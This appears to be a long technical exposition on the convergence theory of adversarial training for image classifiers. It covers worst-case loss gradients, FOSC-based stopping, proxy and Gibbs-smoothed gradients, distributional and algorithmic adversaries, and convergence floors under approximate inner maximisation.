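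Under strong concavity, the derivation above also gives μ‖δ̂ − δ*‖² ≤ ∇_δ ℓ(θ,δ̂)·(δ* − δ̂) ≤ c(δ̂). Wang and colleagues conclude that the gradient error is at most M√(c/μ). This bound can be much looser than the similar one based on the loss gap. In the example with μ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05, the true error at δ̂ = 0.4 is 0.1. The loss-gap bound is also 0.1, but the FOSC value c = 0.006 gives a bound of 0.245.

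When the loss is not concave in δ, a low FOSC does not guarantee a small gap. In the one-unit ReLU network at θ = 1, FOSC is zero at δ = 0, even though the loss there is the lowest in S and the gap is 1. For a concave loss the gap never exceeds FOSC, but at the start of the attack on the classifier the gap is 0.139 and FOSC is 0.120, because the logistic loss is convex in δ.

### Training with the measure

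FOSC still tracks attack strength on real networks. Wang and colleagues attacked an eight-layer CIFAR10 network with 10 steps of PGD and sorted the adversarial examples into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. As FOSC decreased across the groups, accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly. For individual images, the loss levelled off at widely different values while FOSC fell consistently towards zero, so FOSC is easier to compare across images.

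They also found that a precise search matters less early in training. When they replaced PGD with a one-step attack for the first 20 of 120 epochs, the final network was more robust. They therefore stopped the attack on each image once its FOSC fell below a threshold, which they lowered from 0.5 to 0 over the first 100 epochs. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR10 in per cent. The C&W attack runs 30 steps of PGD on a different loss.

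| Network | Training | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer | Ordinary PGD | 66.3 | 40.0 | 36.3 |
| Eight-layer | FOSC schedule | 72.2 | 42.4 | 37.3 |
| Wide ResNet | Ordinary PGD | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| Wide ResNet | FOSC schedule | 85.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 |

The gains are two to three percentage points against PGD and one point or less against C&W. On MNIST the schedule raised accuracy against 20-step PGD from 90.6% to 91.3%. Wang and colleagues do not report variation between runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

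The error bound does not explain these gains. The bound is smallest when every search is as precise as possible, whereas the schedule starts with imprecise searches. Wang and colleagues suggest that very strong adversarial examples may interfere with learning useful features early in training. If so, a more accurate gradient of f does not always produce a better final network.

### Stopping the attack after finitely many steps

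Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, show how many attack steps a given accuracy requires for YOPO (You Only Propagate Once), a variant of PGD that needs less computation. YOPO computes a full gradient m times, and after each one it makes n updates to δ that recalculate only the first layer's part of the gradient. With n = 1 it is an ordinary gradient attack.

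Let D be the largest distance between two points of S. For n = 1, their argument bounds the θ-gradient error by

(MKD/μ)(1 − μ/K)^((m+1)/2),

after two corrections. Their theorem has D where the proof needs D², and their lemma leaves out a square root. For n > 1 there is a further term that grows with n, because the later layers' gradients become out of date. On MNIST, with m = 5 and m = 10, robust accuracy after 10 epochs dropped quickly once n passed a certain point, as this term would predict.

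A more serious problem is that the proof measures progress by the length of ∇_δ ℓ, which need not shrink if the worst perturbation is on the boundary of S. For the loss θδ − 0.05δ² with θ = 1, the attack reaches the exact maximiser δ = 1, but the derivative there is 0.9. FOSC does not have this problem and is zero at that point.

A direct argument covers the boundary too. If the attack adds ∇_δ ℓ/K to δ and then projects back onto S, each step multiplies the distance to δ* by at most 1 − μ/K, and projection never increases this distance. After m steps the gradient error is at most

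MD(1 − μ/K)^m.

With μ/K = 0.1, seven steps reduce this bound to 48% of its starting value, and forty steps reduce it to 1.5%. With μ/K = 0.01, the figures are 93% and 67%. Neither argument applies to the PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues, which uses only the sign of each gradient component. With a fixed step size, that attack can keep jumping back and forth across a maximum inside S.

### A claim of differentiability from 2025

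In *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025) study an adversary that changes the weights of groups of training data, not the inputs. They state that the maximum over the weights is differentiable because the objective is smooth in θ and the set of weights is compact and convex. These conditions don't guarantee differentiability. The function θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, meets both, but its maximum over δ is |θ|, which is not differentiable at θ = 0.

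Their conclusion is nevertheless correct, because the objective also contains a penalty term, −λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the weights π₁, π₂, … are from a set of reference weights. The penalty term's second derivative with respect to πᵢ is −λ/πᵢ, which is at most −λ because no weight exceeds 1. The objective is therefore strongly concave with μ = λ, and the worst weights are unique.

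For example, let two groups have losses θ and −θ and equal reference weights. Without the penalty, the maximum is |θ|, which has a kink at 0. With it, the maximum is λ log cosh(θ/λ), which has gradient tanh(θ/λ) and no kink. The penalty also changes the value of the maximum, which at θ = 0.05 and λ = 0.1 is 0.012 instead of 0.05. As λ tends to 0, the kink returns, so their bound on the number of training steps grows without limit.

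Any positive λ is enough here because the weighted loss is linear in the weights, so it has no upward curvature for the penalty to offset. An input perturbation passes through the network, so the loss can curve upward in it, and the coefficient on the distance penalty must exceed K. The result for data weights therefore does not establish that f is differentiable for a pixel attack. The paper does include an experiment on adversarial attacks, but the weights there determine how often training uses each of several attacks.

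### Do deep networks meet the assumption?

A ReLU network with the usual cross-entropy loss cannot be strongly concave in δ over an ℓ∞ ball. ReLU units divide the ball into regions, and within each region the network's output scores are linear in δ. Cross-entropy is convex in those scores, so the loss is convex in δ in each region. A function cannot be both convex and strongly concave on a region with positive volume. Wang and colleagues call their assumption local, but their definition applies it to every pair of points in the ball. Seidman and colleagues exclude ReLU units, but only because their proof needs derivatives.

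Experiments also contradict the assumption of strong concavity, which allows only one peak. Mądry and colleagues found many peaks, with a convex dip in the loss between them. If the loss were strongly concave, its value midway between two of these peaks would exceed the average of its values at the peaks by at least μ/8 times the squared distance between them.

The loss of a network with smooth activations may still be strongly concave near an individual peak. An approximate search can also give an accurate gradient without any concavity if the worst perturbation is at a corner of S. Suppose that throughout S each coordinate of ∇_δ ℓ keeps its sign and has size at least b. The loss then falls by at least b times the summed coordinate distances from the best corner, so a gap of η gives a gradient error of at most Mη/b, which is proportional to η rather than its square root. The two-input classifier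 meets this condition with b ≈ 0.25. The bound fails near the kinks in the classifier's worst-case loss, where a weight approaches zero, because b then tends to zero.

Mądry and colleagues use a smaller set S′ for searches that stop at a lower peak. If that peak is isolated and the loss is strongly concave near it, S′ can be a small convex set around the peak, and the smoothness result above applies to the maximum over S′. A step that lowers this maximum can still raise the maximum over S. The earlier pair of perturbations, with losses θ·a and θ·b for a = (2, 1) and b = (−1, 1), gives an example. At θ = (0.02, 0) the losses are 0.04 and −0.02. If the search returns the second perturbation, a step with α = 0.1 moves θ to (0.12, −0.1). The maximum over S′, which contains only that perturbation, falls from −0.02 to −0.22, while the true worst-case loss rises from 0.04 to 0.14.

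S′ can also change when the attack finds a different peak, so successive training steps may reduce different functions. The similar losses at different peaks suggest that the maximum over S′ is often close in value to f, but the gradients may still differ, as with θδ near zero.

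## What does averaging gradients over approximate maximisers compute?

PGD starts from a random point of S, so two attacks on the same input at the same θ can return different perturbations with different θ-gradients. Each training step uses the gradient from one such attack, but over many steps training follows a direction closer to the average of these gradients. This average is the quantity that researchers can analyse in convergence proofs when f has no gradient.

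Let q be the distribution of the perturbation that the attack returns. It usually depends on θ, because the attack climbs a loss that depends on θ. The proxy gradient is

ĝ(θ) = the expected value of ∇_θ ℓ(θ,δ) for δ drawn from q.

If q gives weights q₁, …, q_N to N perturbations, ĝ(θ) is the average of their θ-gradients with those weights. The gradient from a single attack has expected value ĝ(θ), so it is an unbiased estimate of ĝ(θ) but not, in general, of ∇f(θ).

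For example, let ℓ(θ,δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, and suppose PGD starts from a uniformly random point and can travel a total distance of 1. For positive θ, half of the attacks reach the worst perturbation, δ = 1. The others stop between 0 and 1, at 0.5 on average. So ĝ(θ) = 0.75, while ∇f(θ) = 1. Averaging ten attacks per step reduces the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.32 to 0.10, but its mean stays at 0.75. Removing that error requires a better attack, such as one that can travel a distance of 2.

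The name "proxy gradient" is not standard, and no paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to use it in this sense. Closely related quantities have other names. Wang and colleagues average the gradients at approximate maximisers over a batch of inputs and call the result the "approximate stochastic gradient". *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries* (Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues, 2022) uses "partial gradient" for the gradient taken with the attack's output held fixed.

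### Exact maximisers give a subgradient

If q puts all its weight on S*(θ), ĝ(θ) is a weighted average of the gradients at worst-case perturbations, so it lies in their convex hull and is a subgradient of f. Conversely, every subgradient is the proxy gradient for some choice of weights. At θ = 0 in the example, PGD stays at its random start and can give any gradient from −1 to 1. The average is 0, which correctly indicates that |θ| has its minimum there.

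The average of gradients over approximate maximisers can be far from every subgradient. For example, at θ = 0.01, weighting δ = 1 and δ = −1 equally gives ĝ = 0, although the true gradient is 1 and the average inner gap is only 0.01.

If ℓ is convex in θ, each attack's gradient satisfies the subgradient inequality up to its own gap. Averaging these inequalities gives

f(θ′) ≥ f(θ) − η̄ + ĝ(θ)·(θ′ − θ),

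where η̄ is the average gap. An attack that fails rarely does little harm by this measure. If one search in a hundred misses the maximum by 0.5 and the rest are exact, η̄ is 0.005.

### An average of gradients need not be a gradient

For a fixed δ, ∇_θ ℓ(θ,δ) is the gradient of an ordinary function of θ. If the weights change with θ, however, the average may not be the gradient of any function. Take the earlier pair of perturbations with losses θ·a and θ·b, where a = (2, 1) and b = (−1, 1). With weight t on the first and 1 − t on the second,

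ĝ = ta + (1−t)b = (3t − 1, 1).

Suppose the attack finds the first perturbation more often as θ₂ increases, with t = 0.5 + 0.1θ₂. We can add up the changes that ĝ predicts as θ moves around a square. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 0) gives 0.5, and going up to (1, 1) gives 1. Going left to (0, 1), with t = 0.6, gives −0.8, and returning to (0, 0) gives −1. The total is −0.3. If ĝ were the gradient of a function, the total would be 0, because the function would have returned to its starting value.

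This matters because many convergence proofs show that each step lowers some objective, at least on average. Here the steps do not follow the gradient of any function. The problem can arise only with at least two parameters, since any continuous function of one variable is the derivative of its integral.

The natural candidate for an objective is the expected loss under q. Differentiating it gives

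ĝ(θ) + ℓ(θ,δ₁)∇q₁(θ) + … + ℓ(θ,δ_N)∇q_N(θ).

The terms after ĝ(θ) account for the change in the weights. They sum to 0 if q does not depend on θ, as when the perturbations are random noise drawn independently of the model. They also sum to 0 if all the perturbations whose weights change have the same loss, because the weights sum to 1 and their gradients therefore sum to 0.

For a continuous family of perturbations it is easier to write the attack's output as A(θ,z), where z is the random seed. If A is differentiable in θ, then for a fixed seed the gradient of ℓ(θ,A(θ,z)) is

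∇_θ ℓ + (∂A/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_δ ℓ,

with both gradients of ℓ taken at δ = A(θ,z). This is the chain rule from the beginning of the discussion, with the attack's output in place of the exact maximiser. The second term vanishes if the attack has reached a peak inside S, where ∇_δ ℓ = 0, or a corner of the ball that it would still reach after a small change in θ. It generally does not vanish if the attack stops on the way up.

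Some attacks have no such derivative. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the loss at a general attack's output need not be continuous in the weights. Suppose ℓ(θ,δ) = θδ + δ³ and the attack takes one full-length sign step from δ = 0, ending at δ = 1 if θ is positive and at δ = −1 if θ is negative. As θ rises through 0, the loss at the attack's output jumps from −1 to 1, while the true worst-case loss stays close to 1.

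Including the extra term does not always help. Suppose two perturbations have losses of 1 and 0 whatever θ is, and the attack returns the first with probability t(θ) and the second otherwise. The proxy gradient is 0, which is correct because f is 1 everywhere. The expected loss is t(θ), and stepping against its gradient makes the attack fail more often without making the model more robust. Researchers call this gradient masking.

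### Which averages reduce the worst-case loss

At θ = (0, 0) the losses θ·a and θ·b tie, so −ĝ is a descent direction for f exactly when ĝ has a positive inner product with both a and b. These inner products are 6t − 1 and 2 − 3t, so t must lie between 1/6 and 2/3.

| Weight t on a | ĝ | Slope of f along −ĝ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (−0.7, 1) | 0.4 |
| 1/3 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | (1.7, 1) | 0.7 |

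The weight t = 1/3 gives the shortest vector in the convex hull, which is the vector DDi is designed to find. Equal weights also work here, but they can fail in other cases because a long gradient can dominate the average. If the first gradient is c = (4, 1) instead of a, t must lie between 0.15 and 0.4, so a step against the equally weighted average (t = 1/2) raises f.

Even when the average is good, a single sampled step at the tie raises f, because it uses either a or b alone. The benefit comes only over several steps.

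### Gibbs weights and the smoothed maximum

For one choice of weights, the proxy gradient is the exact gradient of a known function. Gibbs weights are proportional to exp(ℓ(θ,δᵢ)/τ), where the temperature τ is a positive number. A low temperature concentrates the weight on the highest losses, and a high one spreads it almost evenly. Define the smoothed maximum over N perturbations as

f_τ(θ) = τ log[ (1/N)(exp(ℓ(θ,δ₁)/τ) + … + exp(ℓ(θ,δ_N)/τ)) ].

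When we differentiate f_τ(θ), the factor τ in front cancels the 1/τ from each exponent. This leaves the sum of exp(ℓ(θ,δᵢ)/τ) ∇_θ ℓ(θ,δᵢ) divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is the Gibbs-weighted average of the gradients. So ∇f_τ(θ) = ĝ(θ).

To compare f_τ with f, note that the sum of exponentials is at least its largest term, exp(f(θ)/τ), and at most N times that term. Taking logarithms gives

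f(θ) − τ log N ≤ f_τ(θ) ≤ f(θ).

*A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex-nonconcave minEmax problems* (Liu, Khan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same smoothing, called log-mean-exp there. It bounds the gap by 2τ log N, although the tighter bound τ log N also holds.

The log N term appears because many weaker perturbations can together outweigh a single strong one. Suppose one perturbation has a loss of 2 and a thousand others have a loss of 1. At τ = 0.2, the worst one gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of each of the others, but only 13% of the total weight. At τ = 0.1, it gets 96%.

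A lower temperature makes f_τ less smooth. When θ moves, the weight qᵢ changes at the rate

∇qᵢ = qᵢ(∇_θ ℓ(θ,δᵢ) − ĝ)/τ,

so weight shifts towards perturbations whose losses rise faster than average. Differentiating ĝ therefore gives two parts. One is the average curvature of the individual losses, which is at most L. The other is the covariance matrix of their gradients under q, divided by τ. If no gradient is longer than G, the variance in any direction is at most G², so f_τ is smooth with constant

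L + G²/τ.

Liu, Khan and colleagues prove the same constant without assuming second derivatives.

For ℓ = θδ with two perturbations, δ = 1 and δ = −1, the gradient of f_τ is tanh(θ/τ), as in the earlier example of two data groups with a divergence penalty. At θ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the gradient is 0.46, whereas the gradient of the worst-case loss |θ| is 1. At the same θ with τ = 0.01, the gradient of f_τ is 0.9999. The slope of tanh(θ/τ) at 0 is 1/τ, so this example attains the smoothness bound with L = 0 and G = 1.

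Even here, the proxy gradient differs from the gradient of the expected loss. The expected loss is θ tanh(θ/τ), and its derivative at θ = 0.05 is 0.86. The change in the weights contributes 0.39 of this, nearly as much as the proxy gradient.

A small enough step against a nonzero Gibbs average always reduces f_τ, but it can raise f. With gradients c = (4, 1) and b = (−1, 1), the tie at θ = (0, 0) gives equal weights and ĝ = (1.5, 1). Along −ĝ, f_τ initially falls at a rate of 3.25 while f rises at a rate of 0.5. Since f never exceeds f_τ by more than τ log 2, f can rise only a limited amount while f_τ falls.

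### Smoothing over a whole ball

If S is a ball instead of a finite set, the average over N perturbations becomes an average over uniformly random δ. This changes the smoothed function even when f stays the same. At θ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, the Gibbs gradient is 0.46 when S contains only the endpoints −1 and 1. It falls to 0.16 when δ is uniform on the interval between them, because most of the interval has a lower loss than the maximising endpoint.

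The gap now depends on how much of S has a nearly maximal loss. If the loss changes by at most l times the distance δ moves, it stays within lr of the maximum at every point of S within a distance r of a worst perturbation. In d dimensions, such a region may occupy only a fraction of about (r/D)^d of S, where D is the diameter of S. Choosing r of the same order as τ leads to a gap of order τd log(D/τ), apart from a term proportional to lτ. The bound that Liu, Khan and colleagues prove is

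2τ[ l + d log((1 + 2D)/τ) ].

For the MNIST ball, d = 784 and D = 16.8. Without the l term, the bound is about 16 at τ = 0.001, while a classifier that guesses at random among ten digits has a loss of 2.3. Reducing the bound to 0.1 requires τ to be about 4 × 10⁻⁶, at which the smoothness constant could be as large as 250,000 G². These are worst-case figures, and the real gap is smaller if large parts of the ball have nearly maximal losses.

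Computing the Gibbs average is also harder. One can evaluate every perturbation in a finite set, but in a high-dimensional ball, uniformly random perturbations are much weaker than those from an attack, so a sample may miss the region that carries most of the weight. Liu, Khan and colleagues suggest Langevin methods, which add random noise to gradient ascent so that δ visits each region roughly in proportion to its Gibbs weight, though their main convergence results do not rely on these methods. They also lower τ during training, because a method with a fixed τ minimises f_τ rather than f.

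Ordinary PGD weights each peak by how many starting points lead to it, regardless of the peak's height, so the weights are not Gibbs weights. A broad, low peak can receive more weight than a narrow, high one at any number of PGD steps. The smoothing results therefore do not show that adversarial training with random starts follows the gradient of a smoothed f.

### Adversarial Distributional Training

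Adversarial Distributional Training, or ADT, makes the distribution of perturbations part of the inner problem. Dong, Deng and colleagues, who introduced it in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, choose a distribution p over S for each input to maximise

J(p,θ) = the expected loss under p + λH(p).

Here H(p) = −E[log p(δ)] is the entropy of p, which is larger when p is more spread out. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would put all its probability on worst-case perturbations, and ADT would reduce to ordinary robust training. The weight λ is 0.01 in most of the ADT experiments.

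If p could be any distribution, the solution would be the Gibbs distribution with τ = λ. For N perturbations, substituting the Gibbs weights into the definition of the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives

J(p,θ) = f_λ(θ) + λ log N − λ·(the divergence of p from the Gibbs weights).

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals the Gibbs weights, so those weights are the unique maximiser. In that case, ADT would minimise the smoothed maximum up to a constant.

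In practice, Dong and colleagues restrict p to distributions that are easy to sample. They draw u from a normal distribution with independent coordinates and set δ = ε tanh(u), which keeps every coordinate of δ between −ε and ε. The attack adjusts the means and standard deviations of u by gradient ascent, with seven updates per input and five samples per update. They then update θ by stepping against the average θ-gradient under the resulting p. The entropy does not affect this gradient because it does not depend on θ when p is fixed.

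Their version of Danskin's theorem justifies the step. Let P be the family of allowed distributions, and let ρ(θ) be the maximum of J(p,θ) over P. If J has a continuous gradient in θ, and the densities in P are bounded and equicontinuous, then

ρ′(θ; v) = the largest value of v·∇_θ J(p,θ) over all the best distributions p.

Equicontinuous means that, for any chosen tolerance, there is a single distance such that moving δ by less than it changes every density in P by less than the tolerance. The proof uses the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem to show that P is compact, then applies the ordinary Danskin theorem with distributions in place of perturbations.

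The compactness argument also needs P to be closed, which is not among the stated assumptions. The paper's example of a suitable family is not closed, because the means and standard deviations must lie strictly inside fixed limits, but allowing them to equal the limits fixes this.

The theorem gives a gradient only if there is a single best distribution, and the restricted family does not guarantee one. Let ℓ(θ,δ) = δ₁δ₂ + θδ₁, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. At θ = 0 the worst perturbations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The Gibbs distribution weights both corners equally, and its smoothed maximum has gradient 0. But a distribution with independent coordinates cannot put weight on both corners without also putting weight on (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where the loss is lowest. With λ = 0.01, the best such distribution concentrates near one of the worst corners. Either corner gives the same optimal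 value, but the average θ-gradient is close to 1 at one and −1 at the other, so ρ has a kink at θ = 0.

Dong and colleagues also tried two variants that need less computation. In the amortised variant, a second network computes the means and standard deviations directly from the input. In the implicit variant, the second network turns random noise into perturbations. This allows more varied distributions, but there is no formula for their density. Dong and colleagues cannot show that the implicit variant satisfies their theorem's assumptions.

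The table gives the percentage accuracy on unaltered test images, followed by the percentage of images still classified correctly under every attack tried. CIFAR100 is the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR10.

| Training | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.9 / 48.3 | 61.5 / 24.5 | 95.1 / 73.4 |
| ADT | 86.9 / 50.6 | 62.7 / 27.1 | 95.7 / 75.6 |
| ADT, amortised | 87.8 / 50.0 | 62.8 / 26.9 | 95.7 / 75.0 |
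| ADT, implicit | 88.0 / 49.8 | 64.1 / 26.8 | 95.6 / 74.1 |

ADT gains two to three percentage points of robust accuracy over PGD training. On CIFAR10, tuning the PGD baseline more carefully reduced ADT's lead under a 20-step PGD attack from 2.2 points to 0.9. The basic method also takes about five times as long as PGD training because it draws five samples at each attack step.

Perturbations from ADT's distributions are about as strong as those from PGD. A PGD-trained network classified 49.97% of images correctly under the distributional attack and 50.03% under 20-step PGD. ADT's perturbations are more varied, though. The average distance between perturbations of the same image was 1.95, compared with 1.56 for PGD with random restarts. Raising λ from zero increased robustness until λ became too large. These results are consistent with Dong and colleagues' view that the variety prevents the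 network from overfitting to a single attack. The experiments do not test whether the average gradient is closer to a descent direction for f.

### Smooth algorithmic adversaries

Fiez and colleagues change the objective instead of approximating its gradient. Finding the exact maximum is computationally intractable in general, so they replace it with the highest loss that k specified attacks can find:

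f_A(θ) = the expected value over z of the largest ℓ(θ,Aᵢ(θ,zᵢ)) for i from 1 to k.

The attacks can be different algorithms or the same algorithm with different random seeds. With k = 1, f_A is the expected loss discussed above. The training method draws the seeds, runs all the attacks, and keeps the strongest result. It then steps against the total gradient, which includes the term for how that attack's output changes with θ.

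Their convergence theorem assumes that |ℓ| is at most B, that the gradient of ℓ in (θ, δ) has norm at most G and is L-Lipschitz, and that the second derivatives of ℓ are ρ-Lipschitz. It also assumes that, for a fixed seed, each attack's output is a C-Lipschitz function of θ with a C′-Lipschitz derivative.

Under these conditions, the loss at each attack's output is smooth in θ with constant

L̂ = L(1 + C)² + GC′.

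Adding (L̂/2)‖θ‖² to a function with this constant makes it convex. Maxima and averages of convex functions are convex, so the same addition makes f_A convex. This means f_A is weakly convex, though it can have kinks where two attacks tie for the largest loss.

Near a kink, the length of a subgradient is a poor sign of progress, as |θ| showed. The theorem therefore uses the Moreau envelope,

e(θ) = the minimum of f_A(θ′) + L̂‖θ′ − θ‖² over all θ′.

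The envelope is smooth, and its gradient at θ has length 2L̂ times the distance from θ to the minimising θ′. If the gradient's length is at most ν, then θ is within ν/(2L̂) of θ′, and f_A has a subgradient of length at most ν at θ′.

Fiez and colleagues prove that S₀ training steps, with

S₀ ≥ 16BL̂Ĝ²/ν⁴ and Ĝ = G(1 + C),

are enough for the expected squared length of the envelope's gradient to be at most ν² at a randomly chosen step. The learning rate is √(2B/(L̂Ĝ²(S₀ + 1))). If B, L̂ and Ĝ are all 1, reaching ν = 0.1 takes 160,000 steps, and halving ν takes 16 times as many.

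The constants can be far larger than 1. For gradient ascent with T steps of size γ, the general bounds are C = (1 + γL)^T and C′ = (4ρ/L)(1 + γL)^(2T). With γL = 0.1, C is 2.6 for ten steps and 45 for forty. The required number of training steps grows roughly as C⁴, so forty attack steps multiply it by about four million. The effect of θ on δ does grow exponentially when ℓ = θδ + δ²/2, because each step multiplies δ by 1 + γ and adds γθ. If ℓ is concave in δ, C grows only in proportion to T, and if it is strongly concave, C does not depend on T.

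The theorem does not cover PGD, because projection onto S is not smooth. Fiez and colleagues therefore omitted projection in their MNIST experiment and trained a convolutional network against ten steps of gradient ascent. Over five runs, the total gradient gave higher accuracy under attack than the partial gradient, and both did better than training without attacks. The norm of the total gradient did not grow exponentially with the number of attack steps, so the worst-case constants appear too pessimistic for this network.

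The difference between the gradients is easy to calculate in a smaller experiment, the Dirac-GAN. It has one generator parameter θ, whose correct value is 0, and one adversary parameter ω, with loss −log(1 + exp(−θω)) − log 2. The adversary starts at a random ω between −0.1 and 0.1 and takes ten ascent steps of size 0.01. Near θ = 0 these steps add about 0.05θ to ω, so the average partial gradient is about 0.025θ. The change in ω contributes another 0.025θ, which makes the average total gradient about twice as large. Both gradients lead θ to 0, and Fiez and colleagues report that the total gradient gets there faster.

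The total gradient's advantage on MNIST may arise because the network became more robust or because training made gradient ascent less effective. Fiez and colleagues tested the network with other step sizes, other numbers of steps and the Adam optimiser, but these attacks also follow the gradient in δ, so gradient masking could weaken them too.

Even an exact minimiser of f_A can be a poor solution for f. In the earlier one-unit ReLU network, an attack that starts from δ = 0 never moves. If that is the only attack, f_A is 0 for every θ, so every θ minimises it, while the true worst-case loss is θ².

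## What do convergence proofs establish without a unique maximiser?

Fiez and colleagues proved convergence by replacing the worst-case loss f with the highest loss that particular attacks can find. Other proofs keep f as the objective and treat the attack as a search that may miss the maximum by a gap η. They guarantee convergence only down to an error floor, which more training steps cannot remove because it comes from the search. If ℓ is strongly concave in δ, the worst perturbation is unique and the floor applies to the gradient of f. The worst perturbation need not be unique in the other two cases. The floor applies to f itself if ℓ is convex in θ, and to the gradient of a smoothed version of f if ℓ is only smooth in θ.

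Real training uses many inputs, so in this section f is the average worst-case loss over the training data and η is the average gap.

### When the inner problem is strongly concave

Under strong concavity, f has a gradient everywhere and is smooth with constant L̄ = L + MN/μ, as shown earlier. The usual proof for gradient descent then needs only an allowance for the search error. Wang and colleagues assume that the attack always reaches a value of at most c on their first-order measure, FOSC, which bounds the gradient error by M√(c/μ). They also assume that sampling a batch of inputs adds noise to the gradient with variance at most σ². For a step size of at most 1/L̄, the expected change in f over one step is then at most

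−(α/2)‖∇f(θ)‖² + αM²c/μ + α²L̄σ².

Let Δ be the amount by which f initially exceeds its minimum. The total decrease over T steps cannot exceed Δ, so the gradient cannot stay large for long. With a suitable step size, and T at least L̄Δ/σ²,

the average of ‖∇f(θ)‖² over T steps ≤ 4σ√(L̄Δ/T) + 2M²c/μ, in expectation.

The noise term shrinks as T grows, but the search term does not. With M = 1, μ = 0.1 and c = 0.005, the floor is 0.1, which corresponds to a gradient of length 0.32.

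The proof supports a slightly stronger bound than the theorem states. Before the last simplification, the search error adds (α/2)(1 + αL̄)M²c/μ per step, so with small steps the floor falls towards M²c/μ, half the stated value. Each step also has its own value of c, so the floor depends on the average of c over training. With the schedule that Wang and colleagues use, the FOSC threshold averages about 0.21 over training.

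But the attack stops after at most ten PGD steps, so it does not always reach the threshold. In one experiment, replacing PGD with a one-step attack early in training raised the share of adversarial examples with FOSC below 0.1 late in training from under 30% to just over 35%, so most examples still had a larger value.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU units and max-pooling violate the exact assumptions of Danskin's theorem, but suggest that FOSC still allows a guarantee. Their proof takes ∇f(θ) to be the gradient at the worst perturbation, which is the theorem's conclusion. This step is legitimate because they separately assume that ℓ is smooth, an assumption they defend by citing work in which very large ReLU networks have a "semi-smooth" loss.

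### When the loss is convex in the parameters

Suppose instead that ℓ is convex in θ, with no assumption about its shape in δ. Let δ̂ be any η-approximate maximiser at θ, and let g be its θ-gradient. For every θ′,

f(θ′) ≥ ℓ(θ′,δ̂) ≥ ℓ(θ,δ̂) + g·(θ′ − θ) ≥ f(θ) − η + g·(θ′ − θ).

The first inequality holds because δ̂ is in S, the second because ℓ is convex in θ, and the third because the search missed the maximum by at most η. So g is a subgradient of f up to an error of η. This is true however many perturbations tie for the maximum and whichever of them the search approaches.

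Let z be a minimiser of f, and suppose that no θ-gradient is longer than G. After a step from θₜ to θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − αg,

‖θₜ₊₁ − z‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − z‖² − 2α[f(θₜ) − f(z) − η] + α²G².

If training starts at a distance R from z, adding these inequalities over T steps gives

2α × the sum of [f(θₜ) − f(z)] ≤ R² + 2αTη + α²TG².

Dividing by 2αT bounds the average excess loss. Because f is convex, its value at the average of the parameters is no higher than the average of its values, so

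f(average of θₜ) − f(z) ≤ R²/(2αT) + αG²/2 + η.

The best step size is α = R/(G√T), which gives a bound of RG/√T + η. With R = G = 1, ten thousand steps of size 0.01 bring the worst-case loss to within 0.01 + η of its minimum.

If the search for the worst-case δ can fall short of the maximum loss by η, no proof could guarantee that training brings the worst-case loss closer than η to its minimum. For the loss θδ with δ between −1 and 1, such a search can return δ = 0 at θ = η. The gradient in θ is then zero, so training never leaves θ = η, where the worst-case loss is η above the minimum.

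The bound applies to the average of the parameters over the run, and also to the parameters at the best step. The final parameters may do worse, because individual steps can raise f.

### Choosing between fixed classifiers

A robust-training problem can be convex even when it involves deep networks, whose losses are not convex in their weights. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) keep k trained classifiers fixed and use one at random for each input. Training adjusts only the probabilities λ₁, …, λₖ. The attacker knows these probabilities but not which classifier will be used. For any fixed perturbation, the expected loss is linear in λ, so the worst-case loss is convex in λ however complicated the classifiers are.

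Their opening example uses points on a line. Half of the inputs are at 0 and have a negative label. The other half have a positive label and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. One classifier predicts the positive label only to the left of −½, and the other only to the right of ½. Either classifier alone is wrong on every attacked input.

Now let λ be the probability of using the left-hand classifier. The attacker moves every positive input to 0, where both classifiers are wrong. A negative input at 0 can go to −1, which fools the left-hand classifier, or to 1, which fools the other. The worst-case error is therefore

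½ + ½ max(λ, 1−λ).

The worst-case loss is lowest, at 0.75, when λ = ½. The two moves tie there, so the best mixture is at a kink. The slope has size ½ on either side, so no sequence of approximate gradients could shrink towards zero. The convex bound still applies, because it limits the loss, not the gradient.

The algorithm that Meunier and colleagues propose asks an oracle, an assumed inner solver, for an attack on the current mixture. Each classifier's average loss under this attack must be within ζ of its loss under an optimal attack. The algorithm then takes a subgradient step in λ and projects the result back onto the set of valid probabilities. If all losses lie between 0 and B, the best mixture found in T steps has a worst-case loss within

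2ζ + 2B√k/√T

of the minimum. With ten classifiers and B = 1, reducing the second term to 0.01 takes 400,000 steps.

The inequality for approximate subgradients improves on this in two ways. If the oracle's attack stays within S, its overall gap is at most ζ, so the floor is ζ instead of 2ζ. The starting point, equal probabilities, is less than 1 away from every other mixture, so the general bound gives B√k/√T with a smaller step size. The same accuracy then takes 100,000 steps.

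The oracle is the difficult part. Meunier and colleagues note that the inner problem is usually NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known and most researchers expect that none exists. In their CIFAR10 experiment they also train the classifiers, so the problem is no longer convex. Mixtures of ResNet-18 networks were more than one percentage point more robust than a single adversarially trained network, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Training two networks took about four times as long as training one, and training four took about twelve times as long. Meunier and colleagues ran each setting only twice and kept the better run, so they are cautious about precise conclusions.

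### When the loss is only smooth in the parameters

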